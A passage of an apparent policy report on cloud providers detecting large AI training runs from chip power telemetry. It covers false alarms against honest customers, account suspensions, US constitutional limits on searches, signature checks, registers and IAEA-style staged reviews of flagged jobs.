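A stopped job would probably cost the company much more than showing that the job was benign. At the Amazon price used earlier, 4,000 H100s cost about $378,000 a day, and a customer that had reserved them might have to pay even while they sat idle. Suppose two scientists and a lawyer each spent a 40-hour week documenting the simulation, at the $157 an hour that the Commerce Department assumed for lawyers. Their time would cost $18,840, about as much as the chips cost every 72 minutes.

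### Wrongful suspensions

The closest parallel is cryptocurrency mining, in which computers earn digital coins by doing huge numbers of calculations. Google requires customers to get written approval before they mine. To detect violations, its algorithms consider factors including a customer's usage history and the typical behaviour of malicious projects, according to Google's *Policy violations FAQ*.

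*Project repeatedly suspended* (Harrison, 2019) is a customer's account of a hobby project that ran long computations on Google's cloud in chunks of one to two hours. Google suspended it four times, apparently for suspected mining. Each time, Harrison appealed, got the account back two days later and lost it again about a week after that. Support staff would not explain the suspensions or the reinstatements, so Harrison could not fix whatever had triggered the suspensions.

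Other customers have reported similar experiences. Adarsh S (2020) reported that Google had repeatedly flagged a machine that ran scheduled machine-learning jobs, and had then suspended the whole project. In *Project suspended for alleged crypto mining*, the owner of a web app for live events described being unable to open the project's logs, which Google tells customers to review after a mining alert. Google asks customers who appeal to explain clearly how they fixed the problem, but does not ask for the exact code. That would reassure a drug company with secrets to protect, but a customer flagged by mistake has no fix to describe.

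These are the customers' own accounts, and some may be mistaken. Google says that mining usually follows a break-in, so a customer could sincerely deny mining while an intruder was doing it. Harrison looked for an intruder each time and found no sign of one.

Three companies have described losing production systems after suspensions that, as far as anyone has said, had nothing to do with mining. Their reports are OnVoard's *Our production servers was suspended by Google Cloud* (2023); Ayer's *Google Just Suspended My Company's Google Cloud Account for the Third Time* (2025), about SSLMate, which manages security certificates for websites; and Khanduri and De Arkland's *Incident Report* (2026), about Railway, which hosts other companies' software.

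| Customer | Reason for the suspension | Duration | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harrison, by January 2019 | Suspected mining | About two days, four times | Computations stopped |
| OnVoard, March 2023 | Missed a request for information | Unresolved after 24 hours | Production servers down until the company found a workaround |
| SSLMate, autumn 2025 (third suspension) | Unexplained terms-of-service violation | Friday to Monday | Links to customers' accounts failed |
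| Railway, May 2026 | Automated action against many accounts | About 8 hours | Service down for the whole platform |

Railway's case shows how a quickly corrected mistake can still cause a long outage. Google restored access to the account ten minutes after Railway's engineers identified the problem, but the disks, machines and network connections each had to recover separately. Software that Railway hosted at Amazon and on its own machines also became unreachable, because the system that directed traffic to it ran at Google. A simulation running on 4,000 chips, which cost about $126,000 for eight hours, would likewise need its machines, storage and network back before it could resume.

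The cause of Railway's suspension remains unclear. TechRadar's *We are livid and still trying to get all the details* (2026) says the suspension followed suspicious activity, whereas InfoQ's *Google Cloud Suspends Railway's Production Account, Causing Eight-Hour Platform-Wide Outage* (2026) reports that Google gave no public explanation. Railway itself says that Google acted incorrectly.

Paul Nash, a Google manager, replied to Harrison's thread that people review suspensions, that new accounts are more likely to be affected, and that Google makes stronger commitments to large customers who pay by invoice. He also admitted that Google had wrongly suspended a business customer the previous June and told the customer that its account couldn't be recovered after three days, when the real limit was 30. Railway had its own account manager at Google and about three million users, so being a large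 customer doesn't always protect a company.

Published complaints can't show how often such mistakes happen. Correctly suspended customers rarely write about it, and large companies may settle disputes privately. All of these cases involve Google, but that isn't evidence that other providers make fewer mistakes.

### What providers promise

*Compute Monitoring* (Lu, 2025), a law-journal article, compares the promises that the three largest American providers make about customer data. Amazon says it does not access or use customers' content without their consent, and discloses it only when the law requires. Microsoft denies its staff access to customer data by default and says it gives no government its encryption keys. Google's looser terms let it process customer data to "provide, secure, and monitor" its services. All three also sell confidential computing, in which special hardware keeps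 data hidden from the provider even while a chip is processing it.

Lu also found no public sign that providers examine the details of customers' models. But the promises mainly protect the content that customers store and process. The drug company's provider could probably run a training detector on power readings without breaking any of these promises. The company might still feel misled, because it had agreed to metering for billing, not to having software classify its research.

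American courts disagree about whether accepting a provider's terms counts as consent to a search. In one case that Lu describes, a court held that it could if the terms made clear that the provider would actively help the police. Such a clause would strengthen a provider's legal position, but it would also warn all customers that their records might go to the government.

### What a government could compel

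The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches by the government. It restricts a private company only when the company acts as the government's agent. Much of the law on this comes from cases about child sexual abuse images. Online services must report these images if they find them but don't have to look for them. Several appeals courts have ruled that a service that searches for its own reasons is not a government agent.

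Lu concludes that the Commerce Department's January 2024 proposal would not have turned cloud providers into government agents, because it required them to report only training they knew about. If a law instead made providers inspect customers' data, a provider that had never done so before would struggle to show its own business reason for the search, which might then need a warrant.

Without a warrant, the government can usually look only at what a private company has already seen. Two appeals courts have ruled that officials exceeded this limit when they opened files that software had flagged but no employee had viewed. Two others have allowed it. If a provider forwarded a detector's flag without checking it, officials who then opened the drug company's files without a warrant might be acting illegally in some parts of the country.

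The Fourth Amendment protects the customer only if they also have a reasonable expectation of privacy in what the government obtains. Under the third-party doctrine, people generally lose that expectation in information they voluntarily give to a company. The Supreme Court applied this to the phone numbers a person dials, and Lu expects courts to treat records of computing use the same way. Lu argues that encrypted files are different because encryption works like a lock. The legal scholar Orin Kerr argued in 2001 that encryption only makes information hard to understand, like a foreign language, and that the Fourth Amendment has never protected information for being hard to understand.

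A Supreme Court decision published after Lu's article helps customers who want to protect their files. In *Chatrie v. United States* (2026), police investigating a credit union robbery obtained from Google the locations of phones near the scene. The Court ruled that this was a search even though Google held the records. It compared them to emails, documents and photographs, which users reasonably regard as their own wherever they are stored. A drug company could make the same argument about its input files.

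*Chatrie* gives less protection to power and utilization readings, because customers don't write or consult these records and the records reveal nobody's movements. WilmerHale's *The Fourth Amendment Moves to the Cloud* (2026) notes that the older rulings on bank records and dialled numbers still stand, and that courts have yet to decide how far the new protection extends. It also recounts that police first sought more data on 19 phones and settled for nine only because Google insisted. Customers' privacy therefore depends partly on how firmly their provider resists such requests.

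A foreign company may have a weaker claim. The Supreme Court held in 1990 that the Fourth Amendment does not cover a search abroad of property belonging to a foreigner without strong ties to the United States. That ruling does not directly cover files in an American data centre, but the customer-check proposal applied only to foreign customers, so the people it affected might have had the least constitutional protection.

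The First Amendment protects the provider by limiting the government's power to make companies speak. Courts usually let the government require businesses to disclose undisputed facts if this isn't too burdensome. Lu expects that requiring a provider to report how much computing a training run used would pass this test. Requiring it to report a judgement about whether a model could help hackers might not pass, because the provider can't be sure of the answer.

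False alarms weaken even the simpler kind of report. An operator knows that a customer used 4,000 chips for six weeks, but it infers from a detector that the customer trained a large model. In the earlier base-rate example, only 14% of such inferences about frontier training were right.

Lu also argues that the government could not force providers to write tools that break their own encryption, because some courts treat computer code as speech and the tools would contradict the providers' public promises. This argument is less certain, because the court that first adopted this view of code in the 1990s later withdrew its opinion, and some scholars consider encryption software a tool that expresses nothing. In 2016, the FBI tried to make Apple unlock a gunman's iPhone, but the FBI got into the phone another way before the courts could settle the question.

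None of this would necessarily get the drug company's job running again. The Constitution does not restrict a private provider's decision to suspend a customer under the provider's terms of service. Even if the company has the right to keep its files from the government, it might still have to show some of them to the provider to get its machines back.

### What power readings disclose

Supporters of monitoring reply that it doesn't require access to confidential files. Rahman and Tajdari describe their nine signals as purely physical or electrical measurements, and Heim and colleagues argue that providers can classify a job from non-confidential information. The argument holds for the drug company's molecules, because there is no known way to read a molecule's structure from a power curve.

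But readings can reveal what someone is doing without revealing any content. In *Naperville Smart Meter Awareness v. City of Naperville* (2018), residents of an Illinois city challenged its use of home electricity meters that took a reading every 15 minutes. They argued that the data showed when they slept, ate and went out, because each appliance uses power in its own way. The Seventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, agreed that collecting the data was a search. It allowed the programme because the city had good reasons and was not investigating anyone, but warned that more frequent readings could change the result.

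Chip telemetry takes a reading every second, 900 times as often. The ruling wouldn't directly cover a rented cluster, which lacks the special legal protection of a home, but similar inference works on accelerators. Tang and colleagues' classifier, described earlier, could usually identify which neural network a job was training. Rahman and Tajdari cite researchers who worked out a network's structure from the magnetic field around a chip's power cable, though this requires a sensor close to the cable.

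The readings would show when a drug company's project began, how intensively it ran and when it stopped. A provider with recordings of common simulation programs might also recognize molecular simulation, and perhaps estimate the simulation's size. If use jumped from 200 chips to 4,000, a rival who saw the records would learn that the company had made some project a priority, but not which molecule it involved. Rivals don't normally see a provider's records, but Google's parent company, Alphabet, also owns Isomorphic Labs, which designs drugs.

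The provider already knows much of this from the bill. A detector adds a description of the work, and a report to a government puts that description in another organization's files. Better detectors may reveal more. To clear the drug company without asking it any questions, the software might have to recognize molecular simulation, not just rule out ordinary training. A detector that stored only "training" or "not training" would disclose less, but the provider would have no readings to check if a customer disputed a flag.

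### Would foreign customers leave?

Heim and colleagues warned in 2024 that oversight could make it harder for American providers to sell abroad, including to foreign governments, and that AI work could move to countries with weaker rules. This is plausible, but there is little evidence to test it.

Comments on the American proposals don't show whether identity checks would make honest foreign customers leave. Lu cites two 2021 letters about the order behind the checks, from a think tank and a technology trade association, to argue that malicious customers could get around the checks with stolen credentials or accounts bought from others. Omaar's objections to the September 2024 proposal, described earlier, were about thresholds and open-source projects.

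Interest in sovereign clouds, which are designed to keep data and operations under the control of the customer's own country or organization, is sometimes offered as evidence about customers' trust, but the concerns reported in SiliconANGLE's *Sovereign or not?* (2026) are not about providers monitoring workloads. In that article, the analyst Amit Eyal Govrin says customers fear losing control of their AI systems. The questions he recalls are mostly about whether they could switch providers and take their data and workflows along, and he also mentions fear of rising costs. Govrin runs a company that works with such customers, so he has a commercial interest in their worries.

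What customers do after a suspension is better documented. Railway is reducing Google to a backup and spreading its databases across Amazon and its own machines. One of Railway's customers made an emergency move to Microsoft, and Adarsh S threatened to go to Amazon or Microsoft. Amazon and Microsoft are both American companies, so moving to them would not take a foreign customer out of reach of an American reporting rule. Ayer decided that SSLMate could not rely on a Google account for important work, but SSLMate still needs to connect to Google because its own customers use it.

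The drug company could leave more easily than Railway, because its simulation has no users waiting for it and the company could move the program and input files between jobs. Its main difficulty would be finding another provider with 4,000 linked accelerators for six weeks. If it found one outside the United States, it could let its current contract expire, and the first provider might never learn that a mistaken flag was the reason.

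## What would reduce false alarms?

The drug company's provider had to guess what the job was because nobody had asked the company beforehand. A declaration is a customer's or operator's statement of what a job is. With one, the provider could do the easier task of checking whether the chips' readings still match the work the customer described.

### Comparing a job with a recording of itself

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests that an inspector record the chips' readings while they run approved work, compare later readings with the recording, and review the work again if the two differ. Kimpson calls this the signature check. He tested it in November 2026 on the H200 and current probe from his prefill experiments, and he found no earlier test that relied on measurements taken outside the chip.

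Kimpson's software divided the current signal into five-second windows and described each with 25 numbers that capture the shape of the fluctuations but not their size. He gave these numbers to an isolation forest, an algorithm that repeatedly splits the data at random and assigns higher scores to windows that take fewer splits to separate from the rest. He trained the forest only on recordings of decode, prefill and an idle chip. Kimpson then used permitted recordings from another day to set the alarm threshold so that 5% of their windows scored above it.

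On a separate test day, the monitor raised one alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. The chip was idle for 8.35 of those hours, including when the alarm came. The monitor raised no alarms during the other 28 minutes, which were decode, but that is too short a test to rule out a true rate of 6.3 alarms an hour. Kimpson's retrained classifier produced exactly that rate on the same decode recordings, so the test does not show that the signature check is better on a busy chip. The test day included no declared prefill.

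An alarm from this monitor means that the customer did not declare the workload, not that the workload is training. The signature check detects anything undeclared, while the classifier detects training. During 57 minutes of undeclared non-AI work, the monitor was correctly in alarm 99.8% of the time, and the classifier correctly did not flag training. A higher score isn't a sign of training either, since training and non-AI work both scored between 0.66 and 0.71. A provider that took every alarm to mean training would wrongly accuse almost anyone who ran an undeclared simulation.

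The check suits customers who repeat the same work, such as a weather service that runs one model every morning. It could also help prefill pools, which earlier detectors sometimes misjudged completely. When Kimpson left prefill out of the recordings, the check flagged all of it. When he included it, the check flagged one window in 170, though he tested it on the same recording it had learned from.

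Customers who change their programs every week would benefit least. Kimpson argues that an agreement could require operators to declare every workload, so that any undeclared workload would count as an anomaly. A treaty could impose that on a government's data centre, but public cloud customers pay to run new programs without asking permission.

The recordings also have to cover everything the chip normally does, including sitting idle, and how the same work varies over time. When Kimpson recorded only decode, the monitor was in alarm for 99.97% of the time the chip was idle. With a reference taken from about four minutes of one decode run, it flagged 11% of the rest of that run and 29% of the same work on other days. With the full reference, which covered several days, it flagged only five of 850 decode windows, each the first window of a run.

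Kimpson's reference took about an hour and a half of recording for three kinds of work. At half an hour per job, a provider with 2,000 large jobs a year would need about 1,000 hours of recordings, and more after every software update. Nobody has tested the check with that many declared workloads or on more than one chip.

Some mistakes in the recordings stop the monitor from raising any alarms. In one test, Kimpson fitted the forest to decode alone but included idle time in the recordings that set the threshold. Idle time was so unlike decode that the threshold rose above nearly every score. The monitor then raised no false alarms, but it also missed all 188 training sessions in the test. A provider that judged the monitor only by customer complaints would have thought it was working well. Kimpson recommends regularly running known training to check that the monitor still detects it.

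*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp et al., 2025) lists other ways to handle a declared simulation. The customer could move it to chips that are not specialized for AI, which would make checking unnecessary but may be slow. A verifier could inspect the code or the pattern of data movement, or rerun part of the job. If the work isn't secret, the customer can show it to the verifier.

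Declarations can cause false alarms when the declared operations don't add up to the measured total. Baker and colleagues warn that a verifier who assumes unrealistically efficient chips will leave honest operators with computing time they can't account for. They suggest assuming the best efficiency that operators achieve in practice, and helping operators reach it.

### Waiting for several flags

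Kimpson's monitor started an alarm only after the software had flagged three of five consecutive windows. Suppose each window had Rahman and Tajdari's false-alarm rate of 3.06% and the mistakes were independent. The chance of at least three mistakes in five windows would be

10 × 0.0306³ × 0.9694² + 5 × 0.0306⁴ × 0.9694 + 0.0306⁵ ≈ 0.00027

or about one in 3,700. Real mistakes are not independent, and in Kimpson's test the exact rule hardly mattered. Every rule he tried, from two flags in three windows to five in five, gave at most two alarms on decode and four on idle.

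Waiting longer before raising an alarm can also reduce false alarms. Kimpson and colleagues also tested a rule for their building meter that counts flagged windows over a fixed period. If 1% of five-minute windows without a large training run exceed the threshold, a day of 288 windows should contain about three flags by chance, and ten or more flags would occur on fewer than one day in a thousand. The counting rule raised two false alarms in 2,000 simulated days, compared with three for the rule that multiplies evidence as the day goes on. But the counting rule requires the operator to decide in advance how long to watch.

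Waiting before raising an alarm reduces false alarms from jobs that resemble training for only a few minutes, such as during startup or a short evaluation. It does not help with a simulation or prefill pool that the detector misjudges in every window.

Waiting a day before acting delays the response to frontier training only slightly, since a day is 3% of a 33-day run. Regulators who worry about concealed training in short sessions would want a quicker alarm.

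### Adding a second kind of record

Rahman and Tajdari recommend monitoring chips, clusters and whole facilities together, so that someone hiding training has to fool every layer. Whether this helps honest customers depends on how the provider combines the results. Their chip detector has a false-alarm rate of 3.06%, and the building meter has a rate of 1%. If the two make mistakes independently, a provider that acted when either one raised a flag would have a false-alarm rate of about 4%. Acting only when both did would lower the rate to about 0.03% and still detect roughly 95% of training.

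The two detectors probably make related mistakes, because both rely on power measurements. A simulation with a strong power cycle about once a second could trigger both. A second record is more useful if it covers something other than power, such as network traffic. Rahman and Tajdari also mention counters that show how busy a chip's tensor cores are, the circuits that multiply matrices for AI. A conventional simulation should leave these cores mostly idle.

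| Flagged job | Record that could clear it | When it would fail |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional simulation | Number formats, tensor-core activity | The program contains a neural network |
| Film rendering | Traffic between machines | Several chips split each frame |
| Prefill pool | Size of the groups of chips that exchange data | Unknown, since nobody has tested it on a real service |
| Hyperparameter sweep | Size of the groups | The company later merges the models |
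| Burn-in test | Storage records, which show whether anyone saves the model | Engineers test the storage as well |
| Synthetic data generation | None | Only the customer knows what the text is for |

Network and storage records cost a provider little because it already runs that equipment. Power readings become expensive as they become more detailed. Baker and colleagues expect that a few standard electricity meters could cover a whole data centre, while precise readings for each chip might require a new device between every chip and its power supply. Customers may object to added records, since each one reveals more about their business.

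### Learning what is normal in one building

Detectors make fewer mistakes on work they have learned from. Kimpson and colleagues set their 1% false-alarm rate on simulated buildings, but they say a real verifier should set its threshold from the facility's own records of periods without training. Where no such records exist, the verifier could use artificial ones generated from each new recording.

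A classifier can be less accurate on chips it wasn't trained on, which is one reason for a provider to train it locally. When Rahman and Tajdari trained a classifier on one data-centre chip model and tested it on another, its accuracy stayed above 90%. When they trained it on a single consumer chip, its accuracy on data-centre chips often fell below 50%. A provider can avoid this problem by collecting training examples from many chip models.

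Kimpson and colleagues also propose that each facility keep a list of the regular signals from its equipment. Gravitational-wave observatories already do this and discard any candidate detection that coincides with a known signal from their own instruments. A data centre could list the oscillation of its power controllers, which is slower than the cadence the researchers assume for large training runs. If customers are honest, ignoring that oscillation should cause the facility to miss few training runs.

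Local calibration would help reduce false alarms from prefill pools, recurring simulations and buildings with unusual equipment. But someone has to vouch that the calibration records contain no training, which is hard in a cloud with hundreds of customers, and the work has to be repeated when the chips or the main customers change. Calibration also can't distinguish a simulation from training if their power cycles match.

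### Registers and exemptions

A provider could also keep a register of customers whose work it already understands. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes a simple version, in which data-centre operators record whether each workload is training or inference, which model and project it belongs to, and how large it is. The paper estimates that operators could set this up in less than a year.

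An entry for a simulation centre might list its main programs, the number of chips it usually rents, and a contact. When a detector flagged the centre, an employee would first compare the job with the entry. A weather service that ran the same model on the same 5,000 chips every morning would have to explain the job only once unless something changed.

For serving fleets, the register could record a physical limit. The same report proposes groups of, for example, 128 chips with fast links inside each group and very slow links to the outside. The slow links are enough to send out generated text but not to exchange gradients with thousands of other chips. A provider could therefore leave the fleet alone without examining its workloads. Some services would not fit this design. DeepSeek spreads its model over more than 128 chips for decoding, and services with separate prefill and decode pools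 would need both pools inside one group.

A customer can abuse any exemption by getting onto the register honestly and then running something else. Spot checks reduce that risk. If a provider examined a random tenth of the flags it would otherwise ignore, and a job raised one flag a day, the chance of examining that job at least once in 30 days would be 1 − 0.9³⁰, or 96%. Baker and colleagues suggest a similar approach to storing customer data in a treaty. Owners of small amounts could assert that they comply, and the verifier would check the identities of a sample to confirm that they are small.

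A register would cost little to run, because few customers rent enough chips to matter. But competitors would value a list of how many users each customer serves and on how many machines, so the provider would have to protect it. Registers also favour established customers. New companies with unfamiliar simulations would get most of the remaining flags, when they have the least time to answer them.

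### Treating a flag as a question

These measures still leave some honest jobs flagged, and nuclear inspectors have long dealt with similar findings. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. Its 2022 safeguards glossary defines several kinds of finding. An "implementation issue" is anything that needs clarification or follow-up. A discrepancy is an inconsistency in the records, or between the records and what inspectors observe, and the agency can resolve it by finding an innocent cause. An anomaly is an unusual condition that might result from diversion.

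These findings are grounds for investigation, not accusation. *Quality assurance measures applicable to IAEA anomaly and discrepancy resolution*, a report by the US Pacific Northwest Laboratory, notes that anomalies and discrepancies "normally result from innocent causes". Kimpson likewise recommends treating an alarm from the signature check as a reason to investigate, since the operator may have made an honest error or had a good reason to change the work.

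Several of the agency's procedures would suit a cloud provider:

- For visits under its newer inspection agreements, the IAEA gives written notice, normally at least 24 hours ahead, and states its reasons.
- A country can ask for "managed access", an arrangement that protects trade secrets but still lets inspectors settle the question.
- Committees inside the agency independently review each evaluation of a country.
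- The IAEA has to tell the country what it did about a question within 60 days, and report the result within 30 days of reaching it.
- When it asks countries about shipments that don't match, it leaves out tiny amounts.

A provider that copied the last rule would need a tolerance of at least a third to avoid flagging the developer whose honest declaration left out repeated calculations.

The comparison with IAEA inspections has limits. Sixty days is longer than the drug company's whole job, so a cloud review would have to finish within days. Inspectors can remeasure nuclear material, but a finished computing job leaves only logs. The IAEA also counts being refused access it has a right to as a possible anomaly. If a provider copied that rule without managed access, a customer protecting its trade secrets would look guilty.

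Human follow-up also requires staff. Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* reports that the agency carried out more than 3,000 verification activities in the field that year, at over 1,300 sites. By the earlier estimate, 25 American providers might together produce 1,500 false flags a year, about half that number, though employees could settle most of them at a desk.

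### A staged review of one customer

Baker and colleagues set out a series of escalating responses to ambiguous evidence. The verifier asks for clarification, then looks more closely at the suspicious activity, then uses more intrusive methods, and in extreme cases demands a pause while it investigates. They wrote this for states, but a provider could follow the same steps.

In such a review, an employee could clear the drug company's original job from the bill in a few minutes, without contacting the company. Its 4,000 H100s could perform at most 1.5 × 10^25 operations in six weeks, well below the American threshold of 10^26. To reach the EU's threshold of 10^25, the chips would have to average 69% of their peak speed, but good AI training averages around 50%, according to Baker and colleagues.

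If the company had instead rented 12,000 H100s for the same six weeks, the job would come to 2.2 × 10^25 operations at 50% of peak speed. A provider that reviews any job that could exceed 10^25 operations would therefore review it. Tensor-core activity would not rule out training either, because the simulations use a neural network.

**Days 1 and 2.** The detector flags the job, and the provider waits a day to see whether the flags continue, which they do. An employee finds no entry for the company in the register and sees one large group of chips in the network records. The employee can't read the instruction counters because the company controls all the software on its machines.

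On day 3, the provider sends the company a written notice. It explains which readings led to the flag, and asks what the job is, roughly how many operations it needs, and when it will end. The company keeps access to its machines.

On day 6, the company replies with the name and version of its program, the number of atoms and the number of time steps. It doesn't name the protein or the candidate drugs.

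On days 7 to 9, the company runs the same program on a protein whose structure is already public, using 64 chips for an hour each day. The provider compares the telemetry with that of the flagged job. The public protein needs to have about as many atoms as the secret one, because Jain and colleagues found that the size of the input can change a program's power use. The test runs on three days to guard against the problem that Kimpson had with recordings from a single day. At the Amazon price, the chips cost about $750 in total.

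On day 10, a second employee who had no part in the investigation reads the file. If the readings match, the provider closes the case, tells the company in writing, and adds the program to the register.

A match would be good evidence but not proof, since 64 chips can't reproduce the traffic of 12,000. If the readings didn't match, the provider could propose managed access, in which an outside expert, bound to secrecy, would examine the input files on the company's own computer and report only whether the job is training a model. Baker and colleagues recommend yes-or-no answers because such answers reveal the least information.

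The provider would report the job to a government only if that step failed too, and it would attach the company's explanation. Waiting would probably not have broken the customer-check rule proposed in 2024, which required a provider to report only training that it knew of or considered highly probable. A flag alone would not meet that standard in the earlier base-rate example, where only 14% of flags were right. Ignoring a flag would be riskier, because US export rules forbid companies to deliberately avoid learning relevant facts.

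Pausing the job would waste about $1.1 million of chip time a day, more than 300 times the cost of 20 hours of a lawyer's time. If the job turned out to be training, letting it run for ten more days would add at most 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Developers have two weeks to notify the EU of a large model, so the whole review would fit within that deadline.

A staged review helps every kind of honest customer, including those a provider cannot clear by measurement. A bank that generates synthetic data can state its purpose, and a carmaker can explain that its model only drives cars. The provider in the base-rate example would have about 71 flags a year, including the ten correct ones. Reviewing them at 20 hours each would take 1,420 hours, less than one full-time job.

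The main objection to the customer's right to explain is that an early question also warns a dishonest customer. Banks must keep their suspicious activity reports secret for the same reason. The provider can limit the damage by saving its records before it writes to anyone. Its employees may also be too willing to believe a customer who pays $1.1 million a day. A second reviewer inside the company is weak protection against that. An outside reviewer would be stronger but would learn more about the customer's business.
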